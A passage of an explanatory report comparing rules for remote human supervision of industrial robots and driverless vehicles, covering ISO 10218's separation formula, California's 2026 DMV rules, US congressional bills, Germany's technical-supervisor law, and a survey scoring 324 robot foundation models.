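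### ISO 10218 and the six-metre supervisor

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who install robots in a workplace. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or national law requires it, though following a recognised standard is usually the easiest way to satisfy a regulator.

The 2025 edition absorbed the content of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and added requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety. One of its methods is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops according to its distance from a person. Leaving out allowances for reach and measurement error, the minimum distance is

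S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the time before the brakes act, T_s the braking time and B the braking distance.

For a robot arm with the warehouse robot's speed, brakes and delays, and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the minimum distance is 1.3 metres if a sensor on the robot triggers the stop after 0.10 seconds. If a remote supervisor has to trigger it, the brakes act only after 1.9 seconds and the minimum distance grows to 6.0 metres. Few robot cells have that much room, and no integrator could show that a supervisor reacts within 1.5 seconds every time. Under this method, a remote stop can supplement the automatic one but can't replace it.

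The formula has an advantage over most of the legal texts because it requires a system with a longer delay to keep a greater distance or move more slowly, and an inspector can check the result with a stopwatch and a tape measure. It doesn't set a fixed latency.

Ding and colleagues point out that ISO 10218:2025 assumes a robot is safe once it has stopped or lost power. This is the standard's main limitation, because a balancing humanoid can fall when it stops. The standard's methods can therefore establish when a humanoid needs to stop, but not how to stop it without a fall. No dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids exists yet.

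### California

On 28 April 2026, California adopted new binding rules for manufacturers that test or deploy self-driving vehicles in the state. The California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the rules the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that, after complaints from the industry, the department's rules adopted the definitions of "remote driver" and "remote assistant" from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary. These definitions separate people who drive from people who advise. Manufacturers must describe a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, and explain how their evidence supports it, but they don't have to submit all of the evidence. The department also declined to prescribe one technical standard, because none covers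 all of automated driving.

The rules touch on most of the supervisor's functions:

- Response time: manufacturers must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*.
- Competence: the text in force before 2026, in Justia's *California Code of Regulations*, already required a training programme for remote operators.
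- Protection: the California DMV includes remote assistance systems in its definition of cyber security.
- Records: from 1 July 2026, police can issue a notice when a vehicle appears to break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

Since July, state law has also required an emergency phone line and a voice link to a remote human operator, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a further bill, *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

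The department dropped its reports on "disengagements", which counted every time somebody switched off the automated driving, because they gave little insight into safety. The replacement reports count only when a test driver takes over after a serious system failure. They measure the vehicle better, but they won't show how often remote staff help driverless cars, the figure that the companies withheld from the Senate inquiry.

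The rules don't appear to set a staffing ratio either. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, they allow the department to limit a company's fleet size, speed or area when public safety requires it. Limiting fleet size could have a similar effect to a staffing ratio, since a smaller fleet makes fewer calls. But the department may well use this power only after cars have blocked the streets.

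California's SB 1246, which was awaiting a vote in the state Assembly on 19 August 2026, would go further. *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), written for a lobby group of California cities that supports the bill, describes its requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers, manual override systems and technicians who can reach a stranded car.

### Proposals in the US Congress

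No U.S. federal statute yet sets standards for remote staff. The most relevant proposal is the *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026), which Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced in the House on 28 July. It would require manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving systems to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds at any hour, starting 90 days after the bill became law. Driverless vehicles would have to comply within two minutes of an authority's instruction to avoid an area.

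The 30-second limit addresses the long waits that San Francisco's dispatchers had during the power cut. It covers calls from emergency services but not from cars, so a company could meet the limit while 2,000 of its vehicles waited in traffic for an agent.

The bill defines remote staff as people with "situational awareness" who can move, direct or immobilise the vehicle. It contains no test of that awareness, no latency limit and no staffing ratio. It would also give the Secretary of Transportation two years to issue minimum standards for how emergency workers can move, disable or tow a vehicle, reach remote staff, and recover video. Companies would then have another year to comply.

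*Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that Waymo said minimum guidelines would provide a consistent framework, but didn't commit to supporting the bill. Waymo gives up little by endorsing such guidelines, since California already holds it to the same 30-second limit as the bill.

Other proposals deal mainly with records. Senator Markey's office (2026) introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January, which would make companies report mileage, unplanned stoppages and injuries. *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the SELF DRIVE Act would create a repository for crash reports and quarterly mileage. The stoppage reports would be the most useful for judging supervision, because they would show how often a car got stuck and had to wait.

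Senator Edward J. Markey's office has also promised a bill that would set standards for latency, location and qualifications, and require reporting. It would be the most direct attempt to set numerical requirements for remote assistance, but no text appears to be public yet.

### Germany: one law for advising, another for driving

Germany regulates remote supervision and remote driving separately. Since 2021, its Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Since 1 December 2025, an ordinance has allowed people to drive vehicles remotely in approved areas for a five-year trial period.

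Under the 2021 law, a vehicle that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must enter a minimal risk condition by itself, then propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The vehicle must check every manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse any that would endanger people. It must also enter a minimal risk condition if the radio link fails or somebody gains unauthorised access.

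German law therefore requires that the vehicle be able to reject bad advice, rather than relying only on a company's assurance that it can. This ability still protects only against dangers the vehicle recognises.

The German law sets no maximum latency and no limit on the number of vehicles per supervisor, but it requires the vehicle's keeper to store data such as transmission latency and available bandwidth when the supervisor intervenes, and after accidents and near misses. American investigators of the Austin school bus case would have found such a record useful. After a few years, the German records could show whether slow connections lead to more bad decisions.

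### Who should choose the numbers

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | What it demands of supervision | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk AI | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Ability to understand, override and stop | None for robots |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturers | From 20 January 2027 | Remote stop, full view, protected command path, records | Only how long to keep records |
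| ISO 10218:2025 | Manufacturers and integrators that adopt it | Published | Automatic stops and limits, cybersecurity | Formula for separation |
| California DMV rules | Vehicle manufacturers | Adopted April 2026 | Response, competence, protection, records | 30 seconds by phone, 72 hours for notices |
| Bill in the U.S. House of Representatives | Vehicle manufacturers and operators | Proposed | Response to emergency services | 30 seconds by phone, 2 minutes to avoid an area |
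| German Road Traffic Act | Mainly manufacturers, keepers and supervisors | Since 2021 | Deactivation, approval, safe state, records | No latency limit or staffing ratio |

The best reason to leave latency and staffing to the manufacturer's risk assessment is that the right values depend on the machine and how it is being used. A one-second delay may be harmless when a remote worker is confirming a road closure for a parked car, but dangerous when the worker is steering. The Office of Senator Markey also argues that standards should vary with the level of autonomy. A fixed limit can also protect less than it seems to. Every company that gave the Senate inquiry a typical one-way latency would meet a 300-millisecond cap on that figure, but May Mobility and Zoox would fail if the same cap applied to the worst case, although they may have been the most candid in their answers.

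However, a manufacturer that sets its own limits also pays for the staff, and hiring more agents than its rivals raises its costs without making a difference that customers can see. Risk assessments can also go out of date, as Waymo's rule about dark traffic lights did when its fleet grew. If companies keep their assessments confidential, outsiders learn about a bad choice only after it has failed in public.

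Numerical limits seem best suited to results that matter equally whatever the design, such as how long a vehicle may block a live lane or how long a fire chief may wait on the phone. A law could require manufacturers to measure and publish worst-case latency and include it in the stopping distance. It could also require a test with planted errors, initially without a pass mark because nobody yet knows what catch rate is achievable. A fixed number of machines per supervisor, like the one China long required, is the weakest option.

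### Scoring 324 robot models

Regulators that rely on the manufacturer's evidence need a way to tell good evidence from bad. In the survey cited earlier for its call for auditable systems, Kube and colleagues try to provide a common way to evaluate robotic foundation models. These models, which include VLAs, are trained broadly and adapt to many tasks and robots.

The team, two of whom work for Siemens, drew eleven broad requirements from publications on industrial robots, including safety, real-time operation and affordable integration. They divided these into the survey's 149 criteria and applied each to all 324 models, which gave 48,276 judgements. A language model made most of the judgements, following conservative rules, and the team compared its output with expert judgements.

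Even the highest-rated models failed most of the survey's readiness test, and they tended to do well in only one narrow area. A model might respond quickly but offer nothing on safety, for example. This pattern is probably more informative than any single score, because a factory needs all of these qualities in the same machine.

Small differences between models' scores mean little. If the language model got 5% of its judgements wrong, each model would have about seven wrong entries out of 149, enough to reverse the order of two models with similar scores. A low score may also reflect what researchers chose to publish. Researchers writing about grasping have little reason to describe an emergency stop, and a company may keep its safety work private.

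The scores also apply to models, whereas the Machinery Regulation and ISO 10218 apply to machines and their installation. A model that scores badly on safety could still drive an acceptable robot if the integrator includes a separate gate to limit the robot's speed and a wired button to cut its power. Without these safeguards, the robot could be dangerous even if its model scores well. A buyer can use the survey to see what a model's developers haven't addressed, but an inspector approving a robot still has to press the stop button and measure how far the robot travels before stopping.
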